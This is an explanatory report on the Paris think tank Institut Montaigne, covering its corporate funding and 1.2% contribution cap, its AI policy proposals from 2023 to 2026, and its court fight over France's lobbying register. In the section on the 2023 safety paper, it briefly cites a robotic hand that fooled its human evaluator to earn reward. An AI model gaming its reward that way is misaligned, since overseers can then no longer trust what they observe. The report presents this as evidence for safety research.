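# Institut Montaigne: its AI policy work, its funding and the lobbying registers

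## What Institut Montaigne is and who pays for it

Institut Montaigne is a French think tank based in Paris that publishes research and proposals on public policy, including schools, health, public spending, defence, foreign affairs and technology. It has published proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2020. Companies pay for most of its work through yearly contributions. Some of them build AI systems, and others advise on them, audit them or use them in ways that European law now regulates, so the list of funders is worth reading alongside the proposals.

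### History and governance

Claude Bébéar, who turned the insurer AXA into a global group, founded the institute in 2000. He thought that public policy should not belong to professional politicians alone, and that companies could contribute by paying for independent analysis, according to Institut Montaigne's brochure for prospective members, *France's leading independent and nonpartisan think tank*. Sixteen companies joined at the start. Bébéar stepped down as president in June 2015 and became honorary president, according to Institut Montaigne's *Claude Bébéar*. His successor, Henri de Castries, had also run AXA.

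Institut Montaigne is a non-profit association under the French law of 1 July 1901, according to its auditor Mazars' *Rapport du commissaire aux comptes sur les comptes annuels* for 2020. Such an association has no shareholders and pays out no profits. The institute's *Charte éthique* (2023) makes its president, vice-presidents and board responsible for keeping the work rigorous and independent.

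Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt has run the institute day to day since 20 July 2022. Institut Montaigne (2022) announced her appointment after a four-month search by de Castries and four other board members. She still held the post in July 2026, when López Plana (2026) interviewed her for *The director of the Institut Montaigne*. *Think tanks*, a critical report by Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, lists senior business jobs she held at Rexel, McKinsey, Dassault Systèmes, Bull and Naval Group, and quotes de Castries as wanting someone with strong company experience. In *La convalescence sans fin de l'Institut Montaigne*, an article for the weekly L'Express, Lanez and Mathieu (2025) described falling visibility, a run of staff departures and complaints that she was too cautious.

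The board meets six times a year and is responsible for the editorial line and the quality of the research. The brochure, which mostly covers 2023, names 14 board members. They include the chairmen of Renault, Engie and the IT services group Capgemini, the head of La Poste, an executive vice president of the software company Dassault Systèmes, a partner at the law firm August Debouzy and a dean at Sciences Po. Going by the institute's 2026 member list, ten of the 14 came from a company that pays a contribution or from the same corporate group as one. The board seems to have lost a seat since the brochure. Institut Montaigne's *Charte pour l'égalité et la diversité* (2025) states that five women make up 38.5% of the board, which implies 13 members.

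Institut Montaigne's board is supposed to protect its research from the companies that fund it, but its membership overlaps heavily with the corporate world. Observatoire des multinationales found that all 14 members at the time of its study worked for or advised large companies, and that eight had spent part of their careers in the senior civil service or other public institutions. It contrasted this with the board of IDDRI, a Paris institute on sustainable development, which has five members from companies and ten from research bodies, state agencies and similar backgrounds. Institut Montaigne says that it draws its board from diverse political and professional backgrounds, and that this diversity secures its independence.

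### The budget and the 1.2% cap

Institut Montaigne's total income was 7,688,507 euros in 2022, up from 7,529,978 in 2021, according to its *Comptes annuels 2022* (2023). Members contributed 6.77 million euros of this, or 88%. The institute ended the year with a deficit of 43,286 euros. It spent about four million euros on salaries and social charges for an average staff of 40, and about 916,000 on fees for associate researchers and for consultants who worked on publications.

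Institut Montaigne had the largest 2021 budget of the main French think tanks whose budgets were public, according to a comparison by Observatoire des multinationales. The international relations institute IFRI was close behind at 7.1 million euros. The Fondation Jean Jaurès, which is historically close to the Socialist Party, had 2.4 million.

The institute's main argument for its independence is that it limits how much any one contributor can pay. Institut Montaigne's *Membership* page counts more than 200 members, including companies and individual donors, and caps each contribution at 1.2% of the total budget. That cap would be about 90,000 euros on the 2021 figure of 7.53 million euros, about 92,000 on 2022 income, and 84,000 on the rounded 2023 budget of 7 million given in the brochure.

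In practice, the published price list keeps companies below the ceiling. A company pays according to its turnover, and the highest rate is 68,000 euros, or 0.9% of the institute's 2022 income. A member paying that rate would reach the ceiling only if the institute's budget fell below 5.7 million euros.

So no single company has much financial leverage over the institute. If a member paying the top rate left over a report it disliked, the institute would lose less than 1% of its income. At the end of 2022 it also had 4.65 million euros in its own funds, enough for about seven months of spending. Many think tanks with one or two dominant donors lack this protection.

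The cap applies to each company separately, though, and some groups appear on the member list more than once, such as SNCF and SNCF Réseau, or Roche and Roche Diagnostics. Two companies from one group at the top rate would together pay 136,000 euros, or 1.8% of the institute's 2022 income. The institute publishes its rates and its members' names but not how much each member pays, so it is unknown whether any group pays that much.

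Project money is even harder to check. The institute began 2022 with 825,531 euros in a fund for work on postponed medical care. The money had come from other organisations in earlier years, and the institute spent 470,218 euros of it during 2022. The accounts do not name the contributors, so an outsider cannot check whether these sums are within the 1.2% limit, or even whether the limit applies to them.

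The brochure's claim that the institute runs "exclusively on private contributions" is slightly off. The 2022 accounts include 97,970 euros in public subsidies, up from 67,810 in 2021. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors* (2025) announced that the European Commission had selected the institute to lead CHIPDIPLO, a project on semiconductor diplomacy, and its *CHIDIPLO Paris Dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that the European Union pays part of the cost. The institute's members also include state-owned companies, among them SNCF and the electricity group EDF. Institut Montaigne is still not a publicly funded body, as the subsidies were 1.3% of its income in 2022.

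The larger public contribution comes through the tax system. French companies can deduct 60% of a qualifying donation directly from their corporate tax bill, and Institut Montaigne tells prospective members that its contributions qualify. A member that can use the full reduction therefore pays well under half the list price:

| Company's yearly turnover | Contribution | Tax reduction (60%) | Net cost |
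|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 million euros | 21,000 euros | 12,600 euros | 8,400 euros |
| 150 to 760 million euros | 37,000 euros | 22,200 euros | 14,800 euros |
| Over 760 million euros | 68,000 euros | 40,800 euros | 27,200 euros |

If members had claimed the full tax reduction on all their 2022 contributions, the French state would have given up about 4.1 million euros, some forty times what it and other public bodies paid in subsidies. This is an upper bound, since some members may claim less or nothing. Observatoire des multinationales objects to the arrangement because it regards much of what think tanks do as influence work for companies, and taxpayers pay part of the cost.

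### Members with a stake in AI rules

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the EU institutions negotiated from 2021 and adopted in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, those used for purposes the law lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep documentation and carry out a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements) before they sell them. Separate duties apply to companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that only use a high-risk system have lighter obligations.

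Many of Institut Montaigne's members stand to gain or lose from how these rules turn out. Its membership page listed about 160 organisations in April 2026. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft France and IBM France, whose groups all develop general-purpose models. SAP France, Dassault Systèmes, Capgemini, Kyndryl and Lenovo's infrastructure business are also members, and they sell software, equipment or IT services in which AI plays a growing part. The model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI are not listed.

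Consultancies are another large group of members, including Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Bain, BearingPoint and Wavestone. They help clients install AI systems and can also charge for advice on complying with the law. Three of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, KPMG and PwC) are members, as is Forvis Mazars, which, under its earlier name, audited the institute's 2020 accounts. A demanding law can create work checking and certifying AI systems for these firms and for SGS, a testing and certification company that is also a member.

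The AI Act affects many other members as users of AI. Banks such as BNP Paribas and BPCE score borrowers, and insurers such as AXA, Allianz and CNP Assurances price risk. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. It also treats recruitment as high-risk, and Mistertemp', a temporary work agency, works in that field.

These interests differ. A model developer would probably like fewer duties on general-purpose AI, a bank that buys the model might prefer the developer to carry more of them, and an auditor could be content with strict rules for both. Anyone who says that the institute's funders want a particular AI law therefore needs to specify which funders. The list above includes ten technology companies, five consultancies and four accounting firms. If each paid the top rate, they would together contribute about 1.3 million euros,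 equal to 17% of 2022 income. The true figure may well be lower, since some of them are French subsidiaries that could fall into a lower band. The 1.2% cap does not limit this combined total, and judging whether the money influences the institute's positions requires evidence about the positions themselves.

### What membership buys

In the brochure, the institute promises that members "actively shape public policy" by taking part in hearings, workshops and working groups and by helping to develop its reports and notes. Members can bring their own difficulties and experience to the analysis. They also get access to the institute's experts and invitations to events, including breakfasts with political leaders. In 2023, about 100 member companies took part in the work, and the institute consulted more than 500 experts and held 63 events.

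At some events, members meet people in office. The brochure's examples include a conversation with François Braun while he was health minister, and another with Olivier Dussopt, then labour minister, about his ministry's roadmap and priority projects. One of the smaller, closed gatherings dealt with the governance, assessment and audit of AI. Its two speakers were Laurent Inard, a partner at Mazars, and Agnès Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at France's national testing laboratory. Mazars sells audit services, so Inard had a commercial interest in the subject, though he was presumably also well placed to explain it. This is common at company-funded think tanks, because the people who know how a rule would work in practice are often the people it would affect.

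Jean-Dominique Senard, chairman of Renault and a vice chairman of the institute, says in the brochure that membership saves company leaders and their teams a lot of time. Membership costs 27,200 euros a year after tax, which is not much for a firm that would otherwise pay its own analysts to follow French politics.

### What a lobbying register is for

Contacts between companies and ministers are also why lobbying registers exist. A lobbying register is a public list of organisations that try to influence official decisions. The organisations declare who they are, what they want and what resources they put into lobbying, so that journalists, rivals and citizens can see who is lobbying for what. A register is not a ban on lobbying or an assessment of whether an organisation's arguments are sound.

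In Brussels, organisations declare their aims, funding and activities in the EU Transparency Register. Registration can give them access to officials. EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* give the example of an EU agency whose senior managers meet only registered organisations. Such conditions appear to encourage registration. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*, 4,112 organisations joined in 2025, after most of a decade in which new entries numbered in the hundreds each year. The group attributes the increase largely to stricter requirements at the Commission and the Parliament, though members of the Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

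France has its own register, run by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). It covers "interest representatives", the French legal term for lobbyists, and companies and associations on it must report their activities and spending. Think tanks fit awkwardly into that category because they publish their arguments and also present them to officials in person. Institut Montaigne challenged the label in court, and in October 2024 it won a ruling from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In *Interest representation and lobbying in France*, the law firm CMS describes the ruling as significant well beyond think tanks.

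## What Institut Montaigne has proposed on AI

Some of Institut Montaigne's early work on AI dealt with discrimination. A system that learns from past decisions can copy the bias in them. A recruitment algorithm that Amazon developed in 2014, for example, marked down women because the company had rarely hired them. To measure such bias, an auditor must know which applicants are women, but data protection law restricts the use of personal data. In March 2020 the institute proposed allowing the use of sensitive data strictly to measure bias and evaluate algorithms. It recalled the proposal in *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), which also called on CNIL, the French data protection authority, to resolve the conflict between privacy rules that limit such monitoring and AI rules that would soon require it.

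### Safety as a way to compete

The 2023 paper makes a much broader case. Milo Rignell, who had led the institute's digital policy work since 2022, published it five months after the release of ChatGPT. He started from Europe's weak position. In 2021, private investment in AI was $52.9 billion in the United States and $17.2 billion in China, but only $6.4 billion in the European Union. Rignell doubted that even political will and a lot of public money would close the gap unless Europe did something different from its rivals.

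Rignell's answer was safety. Most modern AI systems learn statistical patterns from examples. As a result, they can fail when circumstances change, nobody can fully explain what they do, and they may pursue a goal that their designers specified badly. One cancer classifier learned to look for rulers, because photographs of malignant tumours more often included one. A robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the human evaluator, which earned the same reward. Rignell argued that bigger models and more data would not reliably solve these problems. He also thought the problems were holding back sales, since a manufacturer cannot put AI in an aircraft without being sure how it will behave.

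Institut Montaigne therefore called safe and trustworthy AI "Europe's best differentiation strategy to position itself as a key player in AI". Europe had industrial companies, such as Thales and Siemens, that had long engineered safe systems. France had put nearly 100 million euros into trustworthy AI for critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and French researchers had helped build Bloom, a large open language model. The AI Act could also push foreign companies towards European standards, as the EU's data protection law had done.

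Rignell saw safety as a security matter too. He compared general-purpose AI to atomic physics in the twentieth century and wanted "limiting the development of unsafe general purpose AI systems" to be a top national priority. He cited a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely harmful outcome, up to human extinction, was 5%.

The commercial argument depends heavily on regulation. Rignell acknowledged that safe models are "more expensive and slower to develop", so a company that builds them will struggle unless the law holds its competitors to the same standard. Europe was also behind in safety research. According to the paper's appendix, North America produced 75% of the publications at a leading 2021 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, against 17% for Europe and Central Asia.

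### The ten recommendations

Rignell made six recommendations on research and four on regulation:

| No. | Recommendation | Money proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call from the top of government to bring leading AI researchers to France | None stated |
| 2 | A research programme to build safe general-purpose AI | 100 million euros |
| 3 | A research hub on how AI systems should interpret human preferences | 50 to 100 million euros |
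| 4 | A European "flagship" research project, looser state aid rules, or both | About 1 billion euros for a flagship |
| 5 | Two benchmarks, for general performance and for trustworthiness | 1 million euros |
| 6 | A safety module as a condition of public funding for AI courses | None stated |
| 7 | Duties for general-purpose AI in the AI Act, and promotion of the rules abroad | None stated |
| 8 | A trial run of the AI Act's audits | None stated |
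| 9 | A regulatory sandbox | None stated |
| 10 | A database of AI safety incidents | None stated |

The research programme would follow the example of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A management team chosen regardless of nationality would make the technical decisions without political interference. The programme would start with up to 100 million euros from a state innovation fund and could later raise European, philanthropic or private money. The goal was to create one or two companies whose models could compete with those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

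That was a lot to expect from 100 million euros, given that Anthropic, by Rignell's own account, had raised more than 700 million dollars in under a year. The goal is also hard to reconcile with recommendation 1, under which France would tell foreign researchers that it was not trying to push raw performance beyond the state of the art. A French company could in principle match the leaders without overtaking them, but it would still have to keep pace with them.

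The European flagship was a longer-term project. The EU already had flagships on batteries, graphene, the human brain and quantum technology, each with a budget of around 1 billion euros over about ten years. An AI flagship would pay for fundamental research, including work on the safety of more advanced systems.

Three of the regulatory proposals were meant to prepare France for the AI Act. In the mock audits, volunteer companies would go through the Act's audit process without risking penalties or damage to their reputation. Rignell hoped this would encourage auditors to be "(brutally) honest" and show companies what they had to fix. He named Mazars and PwC, both members of the institute, among the auditors that would need new skills.

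A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, with limited legal consequences. Institut Montaigne wanted the French sandbox to run practical tests with the national testing laboratory, LNE, as well as give legal advice. The incident database would borrow from civil aviation, where people in the industry must report certain safety incidents to the authorities. AI companies might not want to publicise their failures, so Rignell suggested protecting commercially sensitive details and making disclosure compulsory for some types of incident.

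### How recommendation 7 would have worked

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use. This works for a system that scores borrowers, but a general-purpose model can also write software and do homework. France had introduced the notion of general-purpose AI into the negotiations while it held the presidency of the EU Council. Institut Montaigne wanted such systems to meet safety requirements from the design stage, whatever customers later did with them.

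The process would begin with a test of generality. Any developer whose system was likely to be general-purpose would test which tasks it could perform, possibly with the benchmark from recommendation 5. The results would show whether the system was general-purpose and whether it had high-risk uses its designers had not thought of. If the developer did not run the test, a public body such as CNIL could order it to.

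The AI Act's high-risk duties would then apply to a general-purpose system "to the extent possible". Its developer could not realistically assess every use in advance, so Rignell proposed versions of two of the main duties, risk management and conformity assessment, that would not depend on a particular use.

After release, the developer would also have to tell the regulator about any new high-risk use it learned of and meet the obligations attached to that use. If a customer used the system dangerously, the developer would have to act, for instance by asking the customer to stop, correcting the problem or withdrawing access.

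Rignell wanted these rules to cover only "a very limited number of large generative and reinforcement learning AI models" from the biggest companies and laboratories. A system with one skill, such as speech recognition, would be exempt even if it was useful in many industries.

Under these rules, the generality test would have shown that the model behind a chatbot like ChatGPT can write, translate, program and answer questions about chemistry. Its developer would therefore have had to set up risk management and complete the generic conformity assessment before release. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so if the developer later found that employers were using the model to rank job applicants, it would have had to tell the regulator and meet the duties for recruitment systems.

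A speech recogniser, by contrast, would fall outside the general-purpose rules because it only turns speech into text, even if hospitals, courts and call centres all use it. The AI Act's ordinary rules would still apply if someone built it into a high-risk product.

Rignell did not say how many tasks a system must perform, or how well, to count as general, and "to the extent possible" could cover most of the high-risk duties or only a few. The final AI Act sets a clearer threshold for its strictest model rules. It requires risk evaluation and management for models that pose systemic risks, in particular those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, as Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024) explained. Other general-purpose models mainly have transparency duties. Rignell's proposal would probably have been stricter on models below that threshold.

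Under Recommendation 7, France and the EU would also promote their rules through talks with the United States and through the G20. Rignell suggested that the G20 could agree on "the prohibition of AI systems that are not aligned with human interests", perhaps by treaty, once experts had defined this in technical terms.

### A French AI authority

Rignell's next proposal, in January 2024, was for a national body to test AI models and later regulate them. EU negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act a month earlier, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for lighter rules on foundation models. Britain had held the first global AI summit in November 2023, and Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced bodies to evaluate AI. Rignell wrote that France was "now behind".

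Institut Montaigne proposed to start with an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024, since a full authority would need a law. The centre would have three tasks:

- It would evaluate the most advanced models. At the British summit, leading AI companies had agreed to let a group of governments, including France's, test their models before release, but France had no body equipped to do so.
- It would coordinate France's position on technical standards. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following European standards, so the wording of those standards strongly affects their costs.
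- It would help AI companies comply, through a sandbox, testing tools and approved outside auditors, and would take on the cost of compliance.

The help with compliance was industrial policy as well as safety policy. Rignell wrote that it would give French AI companies a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones, and he hoped it would eventually attract foreign companies to France.

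Parliament would later turn the centre into an independent authority, which would keep the centre's staff, money and tasks and also become a regulator. The authority would supervise general-purpose AI directly and help existing regulators with AI in their own sectors. Rignell wanted it to be independent because governments also want to lead in AI, and might play down the risks or cut spending on evaluation if safety conflicted with that goal.

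Rignell took nuclear safety as his model. France had a regulator, ASN, with 516 staff and a budget of 68 million euros, and a separate expert institute, IRSN, with a budget of 288 million. So most of the money went to research and evaluation. He warned against taking the comparison too far because AI did not yet have dedicated infrastructure in France.

The plan describes the authority's tasks more precisely than its powers. Its description of the authority does not mention fines or a right to block the release of a dangerous model. It also gives little detail on how the authority would divide the work with the AI Office, the new European Commission body that would also evaluate general-purpose models.

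Institut Montaigne wanted at least ten full-time posts for the sandbox and company support, and 40 to 50 for evaluating safety and cybersecurity. LNE, its preferred host, already had about 15 people evaluating AI. Rignell called for permanent funding, with some income from evaluation fees, but gave no total budget for the centre. At ASN's average cost of about 132,000 euros per employee, 50 to 60 posts would cost roughly 7 to 8 million euros a year, excluding computing power. Rignell noted that Britain had committed 100 million pounds a year to its own institute.

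The tone was already a little more business-friendly than in 2023. Rignell said he did not want to overcomplicate procedures or impose heavy-handed regulation on a sector still taking shape. He still considered evaluation essential, with or without binding rules, and did not object to the AI Act's requirements for the largest models.

### The Paris summit and the push to simplify EU law

France was due to host the next major AI summit at the end of 2024, and Institut Montaigne hoped it would lead to real global governance, perhaps even a "Paris Agreement on AI". The AI Action Summit eventually took place in February 2025. It is unclear what the institute thought of the result, or when, if at all, its views changed between January 2024 and June 2026, when it published two papers relevant to AI policy.

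By then the EU was revising the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws to simplify the EU's digital and AI rules and cut compliance costs, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. On 16 June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the Act, including duties for high-risk systems. The stated aim was to have standards and support for companies in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Texte adopté du Parlement, 1ère lecture/lecture unique* (2026).

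*Normes européennes* (2026), Institut Montaigne's paper on European regulation and competitiveness, came out the same month. François Chimits and Jeanne Lebaudy consulted more than a hundred companies and experts about the EU rules that helped or hindered them. They received nearly 300 responses covering more than 140 regulations, and 72% of the judgements were negative. But nobody asked to abolish a rule they had criticised, and the paper argues for simplification rather than deregulation.

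The AI Act was among the nine laws and policies that drew the most comments. Companies thought it helped standardisation and innovation, but found its duties for high-risk systems hard to implement in the short term. They also complained that the accompanying code of practice went further than the law. The institute did not present these views as its own.

Institut Montaigne broadly welcomed the Commission's simplification drive but thought some of the work was rushed. It asked for annual simplification plans from every French minister, an independent body to assess the costs and benefits of rules, and a three-year moratorium on EU texts that France was writing into national law. The moratorium would not affect the AI Act's own duties, because the Act is an EU regulation and applies directly in every member state.

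The paper's foreword, summary and recommendations do not take a position on delaying the AI Act. The institute may have been sympathetic to a delay, since it supports simplification in general and companies reported difficulties with the high-risk rules. But those difficulties could also justify more help with compliance, which it had proposed in 2024.

Its director, Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, criticized regulation in general more bluntly in the foreword, complaining that "we choose precaution at the expense of action." She wanted rules to strengthen competitiveness and security. In 2023, Rignell had also seen rules as a way to compete, but he wanted to extend them to more AI systems.

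### From safe models to adoption

The other June 2026 paper, Institut Montaigne's *IA en entreprise* (2026), is a guide for companies that want to use AI. Its lead author, Charleyne Biondi, works on the digital economy at the rating agency Moody's. She wrote it with de Bailliencourt and Stephen Shibel, the institute's resident expert on innovation and technology.

The paper starts by noting that the share of French companies using AI had risen from 33% to 40% in a year, yet 95% of AI projects had produced no measurable gain. Neither figure is ideal, since the first comes from a report by Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services, and the second dates from 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own). The paper concludes that French companies have a problem with how they use AI, and that faster adoption alone will not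 fix it. Some wait too long, and others add AI tools without changing how they work.

Institut Montaigne worries most about what it calls captive dependence. A company that uses AI agents gradually builds its knowledge, procedures and past decisions into the software that coordinates the agents. If a supplier owns that software, the company may find it very hard to leave, and the supplier can raise its prices. The institute regards the underlying language models as interchangeable, so it wants companies and governments to focus on controlling the coordinating software.

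The guide has three recommendations for company leaders. They should choose which parts of the business to transform first and decide who answers for what AI agents do, redefine the role of middle managers, and make sure that staff keep the skills to take back control. The other four are for governments:

- Public contracts for AI should require systems that the state can move to another supplier.
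- The state should publish data in a form that AI agents can interpret correctly, and share what it learns from its own use of agents.
- Small and medium-sized companies should get a tax credit for redesigning processes, preparing data, governing AI agents and training staff.
- Europe should support its own suppliers of agent software, such as Dust, n8n and Prisme.ai.

Institut Montaigne's emphasis has moved from safety rules to adoption. In 2023 it wanted France to create "one to two companies" building advanced models that could compete with OpenAI's. In 2026 it wrote that the advantage "will not go to those who have built the best models" but to those who integrate them best, and described the market for foundation models as already consolidated outside Europe. De Bailliencourt called adoption "a competitive imperative" in her foreword.

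The idea of control has also changed. Rignell worried about AI systems that nobody could understand or reliably direct, and about accidents serious enough to threaten national security. The 2026 paper also calls for humans to stay in charge of AI agents, but much of its discussion of control is about companies losing it to a supplier. If models really are interchangeable, a customer can easily replace one that is too expensive, but switching does little about the failures Rignell described, which could affect every model on the market.

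The institute's proposals still include safety rules. To qualify for the tax credit, a company would have to make its AI systems' decisions auditable in line with the AI Act, so Institut Montaigne treats the law as a standard to build on. Some of the contrast also comes from the type of publication, since a guide for companies would deal with adoption whatever the institute thought about safety, and Rignell did not help write it. The four recommendations to governments are better evidence of a change, because none of them would place new safety duties on the companies that build the models.

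## Whether Institut Montaigne is a lobbyist under French and EU rules

Whether Institut Montaigne is a lobbyist under French law is still undecided. HATVP told the institute to join the national register, but the institute refused and went to court. In October 2024 the Conseil d'État struck down the rule HATVP had applied to think tanks but did not decide the institute's own status. The EU defines lobbying more broadly, and the institute appears to have been in the EU register around 2023.

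### What each side argued

Under article 18-2 of the French transparency law of 11 October 2013, a private body is an interest representative if the main or regular activity of a leader, employee or member is to influence public decisions by contacting officials such as ministers and their advisers, members of parliament and senior civil servants. A registered body must report each year what it lobbied for, which kinds of official it contacted and how much it spent. Withholding this information can lead to a year in prison and a 15,000 euro fine, though CMS notes that no court has convicted anyone for it since the register opened in 2017.

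Under HATVP's reading of this definition, any private body that regularly contacted officials to influence their decisions had to register, whatever its purpose. HATVP's 2023 guidelines gave think tanks as an example. The wording of the law offers some support for this reading. It exempts political parties, religious associations, associations of elected officials and, for certain negotiations, trade unions and employers' organisations, but it does not mention think tanks. Charities and campaign groups have to register too. HATVP's *Représentation d'intérêts et transparence* (2025) describes lobbying as a legitimate activity that helps officials make informed decisions, so registration is not meant as a reproach.

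Parliament also seems to have wanted to define lobbying by what people do rather than by the type of interest they defend. The committee that examined the bill in May 2016 preferred this approach, according to *Proposition de question écrite*, a draft parliamentary question by the anti-corruption group Transparency International France.

Observatoire des multinationales bases its case for registration on the fact that think tanks publish ready-made proposals, supply experts to the media and hold events where executives meet politicians. It argues that companies value this influence because it looks like neutral research, so think tanks should follow the same transparency rules as other lobbyists. It also quotes Bernard de La Rochefoucauld, whom it identifies as an honorary president of Institut Montaigne. He said in 2011 that there was no question of denying that think tanks lobby, and that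 the institute's member companies probably hoped for a better business climate if politicians adopted its ideas. These remarks are old, and he was not using the legal definition of lobbying, but the second bears directly on whether the institute defends an interest.

Institut Montaigne told the court that it defended no particular or sectional interest, and that influencing officials was neither its main activity nor a regular one. In a statement quoted by Observatoire des multinationales, it said that it worked collegially and in the general interest. A trade federation starts from what its members want, while a research body is supposed to start from a question and publish what it finds. Registering both under one label could mislead the public about research bodies.

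The institute also relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression and private correspondence. It argued that registration would be costly and take time away from research. It said that being labelled a lobbyist would damage the independence it needs to contribute to public debate, and that disclosure would threaten the confidentiality of its sources.

The argument about sources is a weak objection to the public register, which lists the categories of officials a body contacted, not their names. It is a stronger objection to HATVP's power to demand documents from interest representatives, who cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy, though HATVP must keep the documents confidential. HATVP had also asked the institute either to register or to report all its approaches to French officials. An official who had spoken to a researcher in confidence might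 reasonably have disliked such reporting.

### From the first letter to the ruling

According to the Conseil d'État's judgment in *Institut Montaigne* (2024), HATVP had been discussing the question since 2020 with several think tanks, including Institut Montaigne, Fondation Jean-Jaurès, Fondapol and Terra Nova. On 11 March 2022, it wrote to Institut Montaigne asking it to register. HATVP's governing board adopted its general position on think tanks that September, and HATVP sent the institute a second letter on 29 September. It sent a third on 26 January 2023, and in March the institute asked a court to annul all three.

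On 19 April 2023 HATVP sent a notice of breach, which gave the institute a month to comply or respond. The institute challenged the notice too. On 3 July HATVP published its new guidelines, due to take effect in October. In September the institute brought a third case, against the part of the guidelines that covered think tanks.

The Conseil d'État decided the three cases together on 14 October 2024. It annulled the guidelines as they applied to think tanks, because HATVP had treated regular contact with officials as enough to make a think tank a lobbyist. It ordered the state to pay the institute 3,000 euros in costs.

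The institute lost the other two cases on admissibility. The letters only invited it to comply, and the notice of breach opened an exchange in which it could defend itself. Neither had legal effects that a court could annul. The next step would have been a formal notice, which HATVP can make public and the recipient can challenge. Ignoring a formal notice can lead to criminal penalties. The case reached the court before HATVP had issued one, so the judges never examined the institute's funding, its board or its contacts with officials. They also did not need to rule on the institute's human rights arguments, because HATVP had misread the French law itself.

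CMS writes that the institute challenged its "registration" as well as the guidelines. What it actually challenged were requests to register.

### Interest first, then activity

Under paragraph 10 of the judgment, a body that does research for publication is not a lobbyist for that reason alone, even if it regularly meets officials to carry out its studies, present its conclusions or promote reforms. It is a lobbyist if it both defends an interest and tries to influence public decisions as a main or regular activity. To decide whether the body defends an interest, HATVP must consider its funding, its governance and the conditions in which it works.

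The court told HATVP to consider a think tank's funding, governance and working conditions when deciding whether it defends an interest. CMS calls these three criteria "cumulative", which is right if it means that HATVP must look at all three, but wrong if it means that a think tank must fail all three before it counts as a lobbyist. On the second reading, a think tank with a board of academics would not have to register even if one company paid for most of its work and approved its conclusions. Nothing in paragraph 10 requires that result. The two conditions that must both be met are interest and activity.

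The Conseil d'État did not define "interest". Its English summary, *On principle, think tanks cannot be considered lobbyists*, refers to an "identified interest", which suggests something fairly specific. A company's wish to avoid a particular rule would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a general preference for business-friendly policy would. Campaign groups register when they lobby for broad causes, so it would be odd if a broad cause could never count for a think tank.

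A body meets the activity condition if one person spends more than half of their working time over six months on lobbying, including preparation and follow-up, or contacts officials at least ten times in twelve months to influence French public decisions. Only contacts that the body initiates count.

HATVP's *Répertoire des représentants d'intérêts* (2025), the current guidelines, explains how to count contacts with officials. Repeated messages to one official about the same matter within a short time count as one contact, but an email to several members of parliament counts as a separate contact with each. A think tank director who emailed ten members of parliament asking them to vote for a tax credit would therefore reach the threshold. Testifying at a parliamentary committee's request does not count as a contact.

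### Applying the test to the institute

Institut Montaigne's funding is its best evidence that it is not a lobbyist. The 1.2% cap on each contribution keeps it from depending on any one company. Observatoire des multinationales also reports that the institute does not let companies pay for studies on subjects tied to their own business. But a trade federation can have hundreds of small contributors and still defend their common interest, so the cap does not rule out that Institut Montaigne defends an interest many of its contributors share.

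Institut Montaigne's members do not obviously have a common interest on AI, and in 2023 the institute proposed new duties for model developers, including several of its members. This makes it hard to argue that the institute defends the technology industry. A broader common interest, such as lower costs for companies in general, would fit its membership better, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept one that broad.

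Institut Montaigne's governance gives more reason to think it represents an interest. Contributing companies and their groups are well represented on the board, so they could influence its work, though this does not show that they have. To find out, HATVP could look at how the board chooses subjects, whether it has ever stopped or changed a report, and whether directors step aside when a report concerns their own company.

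Member companies help to develop Institut Montaigne's reports, but the institute also consults many experts and publishes the results. Drafts, members' comments and the changes that followed would help to show how much influence members have on the reports.

The institute is probably near or above the activity threshold of ten contacts, because it exists partly to put proposals to the people who can adopt them. Its events can also count as contacts. HATVP considers whether an official attended or spoke, whether there was time for discussion, and whether a public decision came up. The institute's 2023 conversation with the labour minister about his priority projects might count as one contact if the institute invited him and wanted to influence a decision.

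Observatoire des multinationales reports that President Macron received the heads of several think tanks, including Institut Montaigne, at the Élysée in 2019 and 2020 to discuss decentralisation and the organisation of the state. These meetings would not count as lobbying under French law, because he appears to have invited the think tanks and because the law covers contact with the president's staff but not with the president himself.

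For this count, HATVP defines "members" as people who have a legal or financial link to the organisation and sit on its governing bodies, so a company is not a member just because it contributes. The chairman of Renault, who is a vice chairman of the institute, would be one. If he called a minister about car emissions on Renault's behalf, the call would count for Renault, while a call to promote an institute report would count for the institute.

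It is not clear from the judgment how many contacts the institute had, or whether anyone there spent most of their time on them. On the public evidence, it looks easier to establish lobbying activity than to establish that the institute represents an interest. HATVP would need internal records to be confident about either.

### What HATVP did next

In its revised guidelines of July 2025, HATVP removed think tanks from its examples of bodies that may have to register and quoted the court's test. It did not explain how it would weigh funding against governance, or give examples of a think tank that must register and one that need not. Other think tanks therefore have little basis for predicting how HATVP would classify them.

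HATVP also contacted every think tank in the register to check whether it still had to be there. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), it then removed several of them, took down their activity reports and suspended checks and procedures against some think tanks. The report does not name them. A body's past declarations normally stay online for five years after it leaves the register, so the ruling has led to the removal of information that was already public.

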